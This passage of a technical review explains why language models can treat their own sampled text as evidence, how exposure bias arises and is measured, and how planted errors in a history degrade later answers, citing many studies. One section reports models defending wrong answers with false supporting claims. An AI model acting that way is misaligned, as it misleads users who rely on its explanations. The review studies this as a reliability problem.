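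The model must also be able to distinguish its own tokens from those of others. Suppose half the records of the box game come from the expert and half from the model's own play, and the records are unlabeled. When the model receives "box 1", it has to make the same prediction in both cases. Its best prediction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$, which is too low for the expert's games and too high for its own.

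Ortega and colleagues therefore recommend treating a token and its intervened version as two different symbols. Three binary tokens then have $4^3 = 64$ possible histories instead of $2^3 = 8$, and a model of a conversation has to learn every token in both forms. A chat's role markers can serve as a rough label for the two forms, but prefilled text also appears under the assistant's marker. If the librarian prefilled Maxwell's name, a model that ignored all evidence from its own turn would discard a well-informed answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models can implicitly recognize their own text, but this is not enough to identify who wrote each token.

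### Training with an expert present

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that teaches a model to treat its actions as interventions. It requires an expert who knows $\theta$ and can respond while the model plays. At each turn, the model assigns probabilities to the expert's next action, then samples its own action, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals the action $\bar a$ they would have taken. The model receives a penalty of $-\ln P(\bar a)$, and $\bar a$ does not enter the history. They call this counterfactual teaching because the error signal comes from an action the expert would have taken but didn't. For outcomes they use factual teaching, in which the model predicts the outcome and the penalty depends on what actually happens.

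In the box game, the model finds a frog in half of its attempts, so factual teaching brings its predicted probability of a prize down to 1/2. If the game has a second turn after the model finds a frog in box 1, the expert chooses box 2 and the model learns to switch. The past actions in these histories come from a player who doesn't know $\theta$, so the model learns not to treat them as clues about $\theta$. With enough training and a flexible enough network, the predicted actions provably converge to $P(a_t \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<t}), o_{<t})$, where $a_{<t}$ and $o_{<t}$ are the earlier actions and observations.

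Recordings of the expert can't replace the expert here. If the expert opened box 2 in a recorded game and the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place in that game. A larger collection has the same problem, which the team left unsolved.

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, developed a method that doesn't need a live expert. Their imitator first explores the environment and learns to infer the hidden variable from the effects of its actions. It then uses those inferences to interpret the expert's recordings. They also proved that recordings alone can be enough, but the proof assumes infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in which the hidden variable stays fixed and every combination of situation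 and action keeps recurring.

### An informed teacher for a reasoning model

On-policy self-distillation, a recent method for training reasoning models, closely resembles counterfactual teaching. One copy of a model solves a problem while a second copy, the teacher, has the correct solution in its context. At each token of the first copy's answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token, and training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the teacher's. In both methods, the history contains the learner's own words and the corrections come from an informed expert.

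Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that self-distillation can seriously harm performance in mathematics. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost about 40% of its score on AIME24, a set of competition problems. They attribute the loss to missing expressions of doubt. On 100 problems, the model used words such as "wait" and "maybe" an average of 182.5 times per answer when it worked alone, and 8.8 times when it had the full solution. Fine-tuning the same model on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view lowered its AIME24 score from 54.8 to 20.2, while fine-tuning it on 800 correct answers written without help lowered the score to 51.0.

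The theory helps to explain the damage Kim and colleagues report, though they don't connect their results to the two-box problem and their training penalty differs from the one Ortega and colleagues use. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a student that can't see the teacher's reference solution learns a kind of average over what the teacher would do with different references. An informed teacher has little reason to search for information or check a guess, so the average includes little of either. Vuorio and colleagues point out that even an agent that correctly treats its actions as interventions may be slow to discover the hidden variable, because finding it quickly can require deliberate exploration. A model could therefore learn that its guess about Maxwell proves nothing and still not learn to look up the author.

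### When the delusion shrinks or disappears

If the context already reveals the hidden variable, conditioning and intervention give the same answer. Once a player knows that the prize is in box 1, opening a box adds no information about $\theta$, whoever opens it. Likewise, if the context includes the paper's title page, which names the author, the model's own earlier words add little information about who the author is.

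When the context only partly reveals the variable, the size of the delusion depends on how strong the evidence from actions is relative to the evidence from their effects. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on human drivers who hear the weather forecast and slow down when it predicts ice. A car without the forecast may conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice. The problem is worst when the experts' behavior closely reflects what they know and the environment gives only noisy feedback. By this reasoning, the problem should be serious for a guess about an author, because the conversation may contain no feedback until someone checks the guess.

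The delusion can also disappear with further training on the model's own behavior. Douglas and colleagues define delusion as

$$\lambda = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(a \mid s) \,\|\, p(a)\big)$$

where $p(a \mid s)$ is the policy of an agent that can see the hidden state $s$, and $p(a)$ is the policy that a model learns without seeing it. In the box game this is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Taken literally, the formula measures how much the hidden state matters to the choice of action. Their experiment measures false confidence more directly, by comparing the model's predictions about success with the true probabilities.

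The experiment uses a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code are fixed, and the last five change from game to game. The expert knows the whole code and flips only the switches that are wrong, so the lock opens within 15 moves. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict success after it flipped the last switches, as if its flips were based on the code. In a simpler version with three unknown digits, flipping the last three switches one after another tries only four of the eight combinations, but the model predicted with near certainty that the lock would open.

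The team then trained the model on its own attempts, with failures labeled as failures, and the delusion measure fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The share of locks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the training mainly corrected the model's predictions of outcomes. A model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of locks.

The team proves that this works in general if the feedback is real. When a model acts without knowing the hidden state, its actions are independent of that state, and a model retrained on the results learns the correct probabilities. In the box game, half of its attempts would produce frogs. But Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data without feedback only confirms its delusions. If nobody checks the claim about Maxwell, the new training data will contain more text naming Maxwell as the author. Douglas and colleagues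 suggest that training assistants with human feedback may reduce self-delusion, but they tested only small models on games.

### Do language models believe their own answers?

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with a false claim. When asked about the mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own and GPT-4 recognized 87%. This resembles self-delusion, but the models often had the information to recognize the claims as false. They may also have been imitating ordinary explanations, which usually support the preceding answer, whoever gave it.

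Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran a more direct test. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer while either showing the model its first answer or replacing it with "xx". The first answer came from the same question and the same weights, so seeing it should not have made the model more confident. But when the model received no advice, showing the answer made it overconfident by an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.001 when the answer was hidden. Across all the advice conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it could not.

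Simple copying doesn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the model's correct answers with wrong ones in an easy task about even numbers, the model changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but it changed its own answers only 8.8% of the time. The bias also persisted in questions about invented cities, where the prompt contained all the facts needed to answer.

The researchers then told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. By Ortega and colleagues' argument, this answer should count for more than the model's own, because an answer from a separate model could be real evidence. Instead, it counted for less. Showing the answer no longer made the model stick to it, and the model switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

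## Exposure bias: training on given text, running on generated text

In the two-box problem, a model goes wrong because it treats its own choice as evidence. A simpler cause of error is that the text a model generates may lead it into contexts unlike anything in its training data. This mismatch between training and running is called exposure bias, and researchers have argued since 2015 about how much harm it does.

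### Two averages of the same loss

In teacher forcing, the model receives the first tokens of a real text, called the prefix, and predicts the next one. Let $o$ be the distribution of real text and $p$ the model's distribution. For texts of $T$ tokens, training minimizes the model's expected surprise at real text:

$$L_{\text{TF}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim o,\; w_t\sim o(\cdot\mid w_{<t})}\big[-\ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\big]$$

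Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, subtract the surprise that even a perfect model would have. This leaves a loss for each prefix,

$$\ell(w_{<t}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(o(\cdot\mid w_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)$$

which they average in two ways:

$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim o}\big[\ell(w_{<t})\big], \qquad L_{\text{run}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<t}\sim p}\big[\ell(w_{<t})\big]$$

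Teacher forcing minimizes the first. A user experiences the second, because at run time the prefixes come from the model.

The two sums differ only in how often each prefix occurs; $\ell$ has the same value in both for any given prefix. Exposure bias therefore concerns which contexts appeared in a model's training. It does not imply that a model processes the same context differently when it sampled that context itself.

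The training objective is also not biased in itself. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that minimizing $L_{\text{TF}}$ is equivalent to minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(o \,\|\, p)$ over whole texts. If a model fitted real text perfectly, its prefixes would look like real text and the two averages would both be zero. Exposure bias is a problem for models that fit imperfectly, as all models do in practice.

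One unlikely token can leave a model continuing text unlike what it saw in training. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a system to translate German medical texts into English, then gave it sentences from other fields. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." Its training data presumably contained many English sentences beginning "Do not", but none paired with a German sentence about finding someone, so after writing those two words the model had to continue a combination it had not seen in training.

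Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities the system gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The system gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translations only for the first few words. After that, the random sentences were about as probable, so once the system had started a fluent but irrelevant sentence, it could continue to the end.

### Errors that grow with the square of the length

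The best-known theory of such failures comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that two of them had proved earlier. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert with average probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert encounters, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected total cost $J$ satisfies

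$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, there is no guarantee of how well it acts, so it may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to $T$ of them.

Suppose a model has to write "left, right, left, right" and so on, choosing each word from the previous one alone. It fails to alternate once in 100 words. With the correct previous word always supplied, as in teacher forcing, it makes one mistake per 100 words on average. When it runs on its own output, a single slip puts it out of step, and every later word is wrong until a second slip puts it back. Ross and colleagues quote a formula that fits this case, from earlier work by Kääriäinen. It amounts to adding up each word's probability of being wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is

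$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

For 100 words and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this gives 28.7 mistakes instead of one. For short texts, the growth is nearly quadratic. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 words raises the number of mistakes from 0.52 to 1.86, a factor of about 3.6. For long texts, growth slows because a model that has lost its place is still right half the time.

This model reacts the same way to its own mistakes and to mistakes inserted by others, so one wrong "left" typed by a developer would put it out of step just as much.

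Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the learner act and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. It adds the answers to the training data, retrains the learner and repeats. Under some technical conditions, the extra cost falls to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate on the situations DAgger collects, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length. Like the counterfactual teaching of Ortega and colleagues, DAgger requires an expert who can respond while the learner acts.

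Quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory has narrowed the conditions for it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners that use the logarithmic loss, as in $L_{\text{TF}}$, and the same parameters at every step, assuming that the learner could represent the expert exactly. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only linearly with length, and a live expert doesn't improve on this without further assumptions. If the expert acts partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable, although it disappears when mistakes are recoverable in a certain sense. Language models meet the conditions on loss and parameters, but people don't always continue a text in the same way, so the theory allows either linear or quadratic growth. In Foster and colleagues'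 tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, where total reward was kept on a fixed scale, longer episodes did not increase the learner's shortfall.

### Scheduled sampling and its flaw

DAgger is hard to apply to text because nobody can supply the best next word for every odd sentence a model might begin. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) introduced a simpler substitute. Before each prediction, the training program randomly selects whether the previous token in the input is the real one or one from the model. The target is always the next token of the real text. At first the program nearly always selects the real token, and it gradually selects the model's more often.

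Their method raised the score of an image-captioning model from 28.8 to 30.6 on BLEU-4, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. It also contributed to their winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest. Training on the model's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Replacing real tokens with random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so a small part of the benefit may come just from practice with damaged input.

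The target doesn't depend on what the model wrote, so it can be wrong. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the real sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to repeat the word.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, used texts of two symbols to prove that the flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose the data contain "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and the program always replaces the real first word with the model's. The model samples "New" half the time, whichever city is in the real text. The target after "New" is then equally often "York" and "Angeles", so the best prediction is 50% for each. In general, the model learns to ignore the prefix and predict each word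 from its position.

With a fair coin, the best prediction after "New" is 75% "York", so a quarter of the texts beginning with "New" would be "New Angeles". The box game with unlabeled records gave the same figure because, in both cases, the model has to average over situations it can't tell apart. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had worked in practice because Bengio and colleagues stopped training before the model reached this solution.

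Ranzato and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring whole texts. Their system, MIXER, lets the model write a sequence and then rewards it according to a measure such as BLEU, so no individual word has to match a particular target. This is reinforcement learning, and it would fail from a random start because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sentences. MIXER therefore starts from a teacher-forced model and gradually introduces the model's own predictions. On summarization, translation and captioning, it beat teacher forcing when both took the most probable word at each step.

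### Does the harm build up?

These methods rested on the assumption that exposure bias was serious, but few people had measured it. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this assumption by swapping prefixes. If continuing its own text makes a model's output worse, the model should do better when it continues real text.

They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. Each test began with 20 tokens from a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that came either from the same article or from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens. On five automatic measures of quality and diversity, text written after real prefixes scored at most about 1% better than text written after generated ones. The gap barely grew with longer prefixes, though it should have widened if errors were accumulating.

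These measures don't show whether the new text fits its prefix, and nobody knows the correct continuation of a prefix that a model generated. For a second test, He and colleagues treated the 16-layer model as the source of real text and trained a 4-layer model on its output, so they could compute the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix. The small model's predictions were at most 2.7% further from the correct ones after its own prefixes than after the large model's, again with no upward trend.

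Human raters agreed when they scored 250 continuations per condition on a scale from 0 to 5. With 60-token prefixes, average quality was 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after text the model had generated. Consistency with the prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80, but a prefix that makes less sense is also harder to match.

Damaged prefixes did much more harm. When He et al. replaced 30% of the tokens in a real prefix with random ones, the quality score fell by about 10%. Shuffling all the words nearly doubled the error in next-token predictions. Even then, the model tended to return to ordinary prose, and the remaining loss shrank as it wrote further past the damaged passage. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it keeps ordinary errors from accumulating.

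Wikipedia-style prose may be an easy case, since a biography can continue plausibly after an invented date, whereas a long calculation with a planted error has only one right answer. The team also notes that a model that ignored its prefix completely would show no exposure bias on this measure, however bad its text was.

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia to approximate the distribution of real text. The accumulated loss grew almost quadratically with length. Compared with a model whose errors don't build up, the loss was 39% higher with plain sampling, 61% higher when GPT-2 always took the most probable token, and 70% higher with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step.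 Plain sampling also produced the least repetitive text of the three methods.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Experiments by He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling and prefixes of up to 100 tokens, while the largest effects in the GPT-2 study came from other decoding methods and longer texts. Arora and colleagues' loss has no upper limit, so a few texts that go badly wrong can dominate the average, whereas the distances between predictions that He and colleagues measured are bounded. The stand-in for real text was also a teacher-forced model, whose probabilities may be unreliable after the strange prefixes that matter most.

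The clearest evidence of practical harm comes from Wang and Sennrich's translation experiments. They continued training their system with a method that, like MIXER, scores translations the model has generated. Two native German speakers then judged 500 translations of non-medical text from each system. The share of translations that were fluent but unrelated to the source fell from 35% to 29% for one version of the system and from 33% to 26% for another. On medical text, the share was only 1% to 2% before the extra training, and the training didn't consistently improve translation scores. Together with the prefix experiments, these results suggest that exposure bias does little harm on text similar to the model's training data and more where the model's predictions are already uncertain.

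### Training on what the model writes

The main post-training methods now use the model's own prefixes from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so it trains on the kinds of contexts it reaches when it runs, including those that contain its own mistakes.

On-policy distillation works like the self-distillation described earlier, except that the teacher is usually a separate, stronger model. Distillation is off-policy when the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. According to *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), what changes between the two is the distribution of prefixes on which the student receives corrections. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common form of the objective as

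$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_S}\left[\ln\frac{p_S(x)}{p_T(x)}\right]$$

where $p_S$ is the student's distribution over texts and $p_T$ the teacher's. The student samples the texts, and the penalty is large when it writes something that the teacher considers very unlikely. Teacher forcing uses the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(o \,\|\, p)$, which heavily penalizes a model for missing something that people write. Huszár had already argued that the student's direction suits the generation of realistic text better, but he considered it impractical because real text comes as samples, without probabilities. A teacher model supplies them.

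*DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods give better results than off-policy ones but usually train more slowly, because the student has to generate the text first. The mismatch can also move to the teacher, which has to provide feedback on prefixes it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) describes a dilemma of "dual exposure biases", one in on-policy distillation and one in off-policy distillation.

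In *MINTRL*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches and tested a mixture of them. The model solves a problem in chunks (512 tokens each for mathematics), and a second model reviews up to four of them. If the reviewer finds an error, the software deletes everything from the first wrong step onward, and the reviewer writes a correction of at most 64 tokens. The original model then continues from the correction. Its reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and the interventions stop after an early phase of training.

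The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The mathematics problems come from three recent competitions, and the code problems from three standard benchmarks.

| Training | Math, 1.7B | Math, 4B | Code, 1.7B | Code, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 7.40 | 14.76 | 40.35 | 52.48 |
| Reinforcement learning on own text | 17.74 | 52.71 | 47.01 | 65.83 |
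| On-policy distillation | 21.84 | 40.52 | 47.83 | 58.80 |
| Teacher's text, then reinforcement learning | 25.21 | 51.84 | 59.88 | 70.81 |
| Own text with short insertions | 35.45 | 55.73 | 61.95 | 72.63 |

Purely on-policy training was not the best choice in any of the four columns. Starting with the teacher's complete solutions beat it in three of them, probably because a weak model rarely finds a correct solution to learn from. On-policy distillation has a different limit because it trains the student to match the teacher. In mathematics, the teacher scored 43.06 and the distilled 4B student scored slightly lower, while the same student scored well above the teacher with reinforcement learning.

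Scores peaked when the reviewer's short insertions made up roughly 2% to 4% of the tokens, and the model performed worse with heavy intervention than with none. The reviewer doesn't have to be stronger than the model. In a separate test, a 4B model trained with corrections from its own starting version, which had extra information about each problem, scored 52.29 in mathematics, compared with 47.26 with ordinary reinforcement learning.

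This method's training software treats sampled tokens differently from tokens inserted by the reviewer. Chen and colleagues measure each change in a token's probability against a reference value, normally the probability the model gave it before the update. Inserted tokens can be so improbable that this reference holds back learning, so the best version for the Qwen3 models in the table uses a fixed value for them instead. This version raised the 1.7B model's mathematics score from 29.62 to 35.45. When a model received corrections from its own starting version, the ordinary reference worked better, and the team attributes this to the inserted tokens being less surprising. The reviewer inserted tokens in both cases, so by this account the better choice of reference depended on how probable those tokens were.

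Off-policy training can also work about as well as on-policy training when the student already resembles the teacher. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that carefully tuned off-policy methods combined the skills of several expert models in one student about as well as on-policy distillation did. The equation for whole texts helps explain this. If the student's loss averages 0.0001 nats per token on the teacher's text, then over 1,000 tokens the KL divergence from teacher to student is 0.1 nats. A standard inequality then limits the total variation distance to at most $\sqrt{0.1/2}$, or about 0.22, so the student mostly writes texts that the teacher might have written. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence is 10 nats, and the inequality no longer gives a useful bound.

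### When real text is the unfamiliar kind

Training a model on its own output can reverse exposure bias. In their earlier draft, He and colleagues applied the prefix test to ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. It learns by trying to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real text. Its predictions were mostly more accurate after its own prefixes than after real ones. RankGAN, a similar system that begins with teacher forcing, was slightly better after real text. Even so, ScratchGAN's developers acknowledged that it produced worse text overall than teacher-forced models.

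The same reasoning applies to assistants that have learned from many of their own attempts. Human-written text may be more familiar to a base model than its own rambling. After long reinforcement learning, a human-written prefill in the middle of a chain of thought may be less familiar to the model than its own text. If an experiment finds that an assistant reasons worse after inserted text, this difference in familiarity may be the whole explanation.

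## A running sum with errors planted in the history

Arithmetic is a stricter test of the harm from past mistakes than the Wikipedia prose that He and colleagues used. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a simple running sum to test whether wrong answers in a model's earlier turns make its next answer more likely to be wrong.

The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies to "alarm" and then "coach" are 88 and 57. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and models were nearly perfect when tested separately on looking up a number or adding two numbers. Yet the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B,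 had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversations went on. Each turn is scored relative to the model's previous total, so if the model wrongly answers 60 and the next word is worth 5, then 65 counts as correct. The falling accuracy therefore means that the model made new mistakes more often.

### Length or past errors?

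A longer context might reduce accuracy whatever it contains, or the mistakes in it might cause further mistakes. These effects are hard to separate in an ordinary run because longer conversations also contain more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of past errors from the effect of length by writing the history themselves. They replaced the model's earlier replies with totals in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every condition has the same number of turns, so a difference in accuracy between conditions comes from the errors. In the condition with no errors, past mistakes can't cause a drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100, so any drop is attributed to length.

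In Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, even after a flawless history. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

Larger models handled length better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy, and the team reports that self-conditioning grew with model size. One explanation they offer is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps them learn from good examples but also makes them more susceptible to earlier mistakes.

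### What a rising error rate does to a long task

Suppose a model with a clean history makes a mistake on 1% of steps. Its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $0.99^t$, which falls below one half at step 69. In general, if each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a flawless run falls to $s$ after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Self-conditioning can't shorten this particular horizon, because a model that hasn't yet made a mistake has none in its history. It matters for tasks that can survive a few mistakes, and for contexts that already contain some.

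Suppose the error rate starts at 1% and each mistake in the history adds one percentage point. On average, the first mistake takes 100 steps, the second takes 50 more, and the next three take 33, 25 and 20. A task that fails at the fifth mistake therefore lasts about 228 steps on average, compared with 500 if the error rate had stayed at 1%. The expected number of mistakes after $T$ steps is $1.01^T - 1$, so 200 steps produce 6.3 mistakes on average instead of 2.

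If an experimenter plants four mistakes before the model starts, the error rate is 5% from the first step. The chance of a flawless run then falls below one half at step 14 instead of step 69.

### Thinking, checking and forgetting

The results so far come from models that had to answer immediately. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think first, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may process each new turn more independently. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

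Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step still got worse as errors in the history increased, even when a program had written reasoning to match the planted answers. These models differ from the thinking models in their training and in having old reasoning in their context, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

Telling models to check the previous total at every turn, and recalculate it if necessary, didn't fix the problem either. The checks helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but took up so much of the context that accuracy collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

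The fewer recent turns Gemma 3 12B could see, the better it performed. Shortening the history suits a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the next word. However, a shorter history also contains fewer errors, so this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reduced length and how much from the removed errors.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 48% of those in a simulated household, 33% in a simulated online shop and 20% on a set of general research tasks resembled self-conditioning. These judgments are uncertain, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it cannot find another approach.

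### Planted errors and a model's own errors

The wrong totals in the main experiment were forced tokens. The study shows how wrong answers in the assistant's turns affect later answers, but does not compare them with the same errors in a user's message. If a model had sampled the same history itself, its next prediction would be the same. But a model's natural mistakes may differ from planted ones. For instance, it might often get a single digit wrong but be very unlikely to produce an arbitrary wrong total.

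Such differences matter when models learn to correct errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to notice and correct artificial mistakes in their reasoning. The models were significantly worse at correcting their own mistakes, even when the artificial ones covered those mistakes well. They often repeated an error after catching it.

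*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports an experiment in which the history contained the model's own answers. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it wrote a line that included the number of records so far and the sum of two numbers. The software fed each line back as the model had written it, right or wrong. On each of two machines, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

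Serval then changed one of the model's lines at about step 100 so that its count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. In another 20 runs, every message after the change began with a reminder of the correct count, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

The model that continued from the wrong count made no new mistakes under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, because it kept adding one. A planted error can therefore persist without making the model less accurate at the next step. The instructions were also to carry the count forward, so continuing from the previous line was reasonable. Serval does not establish whether the model applied a rule, treated the earlier value as correct or continued a pattern.

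The ledger also shows that performance can decline without past errors. The model had to flag codes it had seen before, and its error rate on this part rose roughly tenfold after step 200. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, though this left just five late errors on each machine. The most distant repeats could occur only late in the ledger, so the later steps were also harder.

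One error also leads to another in the hallucination snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found, where a model defends its wrong answer with a false claim. Sinha and colleagues see their result as consistent with snowballing, but the model never has to justify an earlier total in the running-sum task, so its new mistakes need a different explanation.

### An unreliable speaker or a copied pattern?

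Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model may drift toward a personality that makes errors. This would be a sensible inference for a system trained to predict text. Suppose 99% of the speakers in its training data are careful and get 1% of sums wrong, while the other 1% are careless and get half wrong. If a speaker makes 3 mistakes in 10 sums, the odds are about 10.6 to 1 that the speaker is careless, and the chance that the next sum is wrong is about 46%. But if the model had sampled the mistakes itself, this inference would be the error in the two-box problem, because the model would be treating its own random choices as evidence about who is speaking.

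Alternatively, the model may copy what is in its context without inferring anything about the speaker. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found strong signs of copying when they tested seven small models on difficult four-option science questions. They planted a randomly chosen wrong option in the assistant's earlier turns. If the models had chosen among the three wrong options at random, about a third of their wrong answers would have matched the planted one. The share that matched was 45% to 87%, depending on the model, after two planted turns, and 75% to 99% after ten.

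*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a more direct test with small models that call tools. These models tend to repeat a call that they have just seen fail, and telling them not to doesn't help. The paper replaced the exact text of the failed call with a description of the failure, and the log-probability of repeating the call fell by 13.2 nats, a factor of about 550,000 in probability. The models could still see from the description that their call had failed, so if they had been repeating calls because they inferred that they were unreliable agents, the repetition should have continued. It almost disappeared, which suggests that the models were copying the wording.

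The running-sum study found similar evidence. When the team removed old reasoning from the history of models prompted to think step by step, the models stopped writing any reasoning, although they were still instructed to write it.

But copying can't explain every effect of an earlier answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked a different question about chess. If models copied, a planted "Yes" would make another "Yes" more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this happened for only 19% of question pairs, and for most of the rest "Yes" became less likely. Some of these reversals may be ordinary consistency, since a person who calls chess a sport might deny that it is mainly a hobby. But the effect also depended on the role given in the prompt. One Qwen3 model moved toward the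 planted answer in 12% of pairs when the prompt described a survey respondent, and in 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The questions were mostly about opinion or classification, so the results don't show how a model responds to evidence that it makes errors.

In the running sum, the right total changes at almost every turn, so repeating an old answer can explain only some of the new mistakes. The model might also be copying a looser pattern, in which the totals don't follow from the words. An experimenter could test this by planting steps that are always 10 too high. If the model copies the pattern, its new mistakes should also tend to be 10 too high, whereas a model imitating a careless speaker should make more varied mistakes. The experimenter could also follow the wrong sums with an unrelated question about geography. The model might get that question wrong if it has inferred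 that the speaker is incompetent, but copying an arithmetic pattern should not affect its answer.

### Removing a model's earlier replies

If earlier replies can mislead a model, software could leave them out. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using four models on 350 real conversations and GPT-5 to judge the new answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping it in full. Replacing the replies with a placeholder lowered quality modestly. Over a third of the later user messages could stand alone, which helps explain why so much of the history wasn't needed.

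Most of these tests used replies already in the conversation logs, so the models read text they had not generated. In tests that used each model's own replies instead, leaving those replies out of the conversation history often made little difference to quality.

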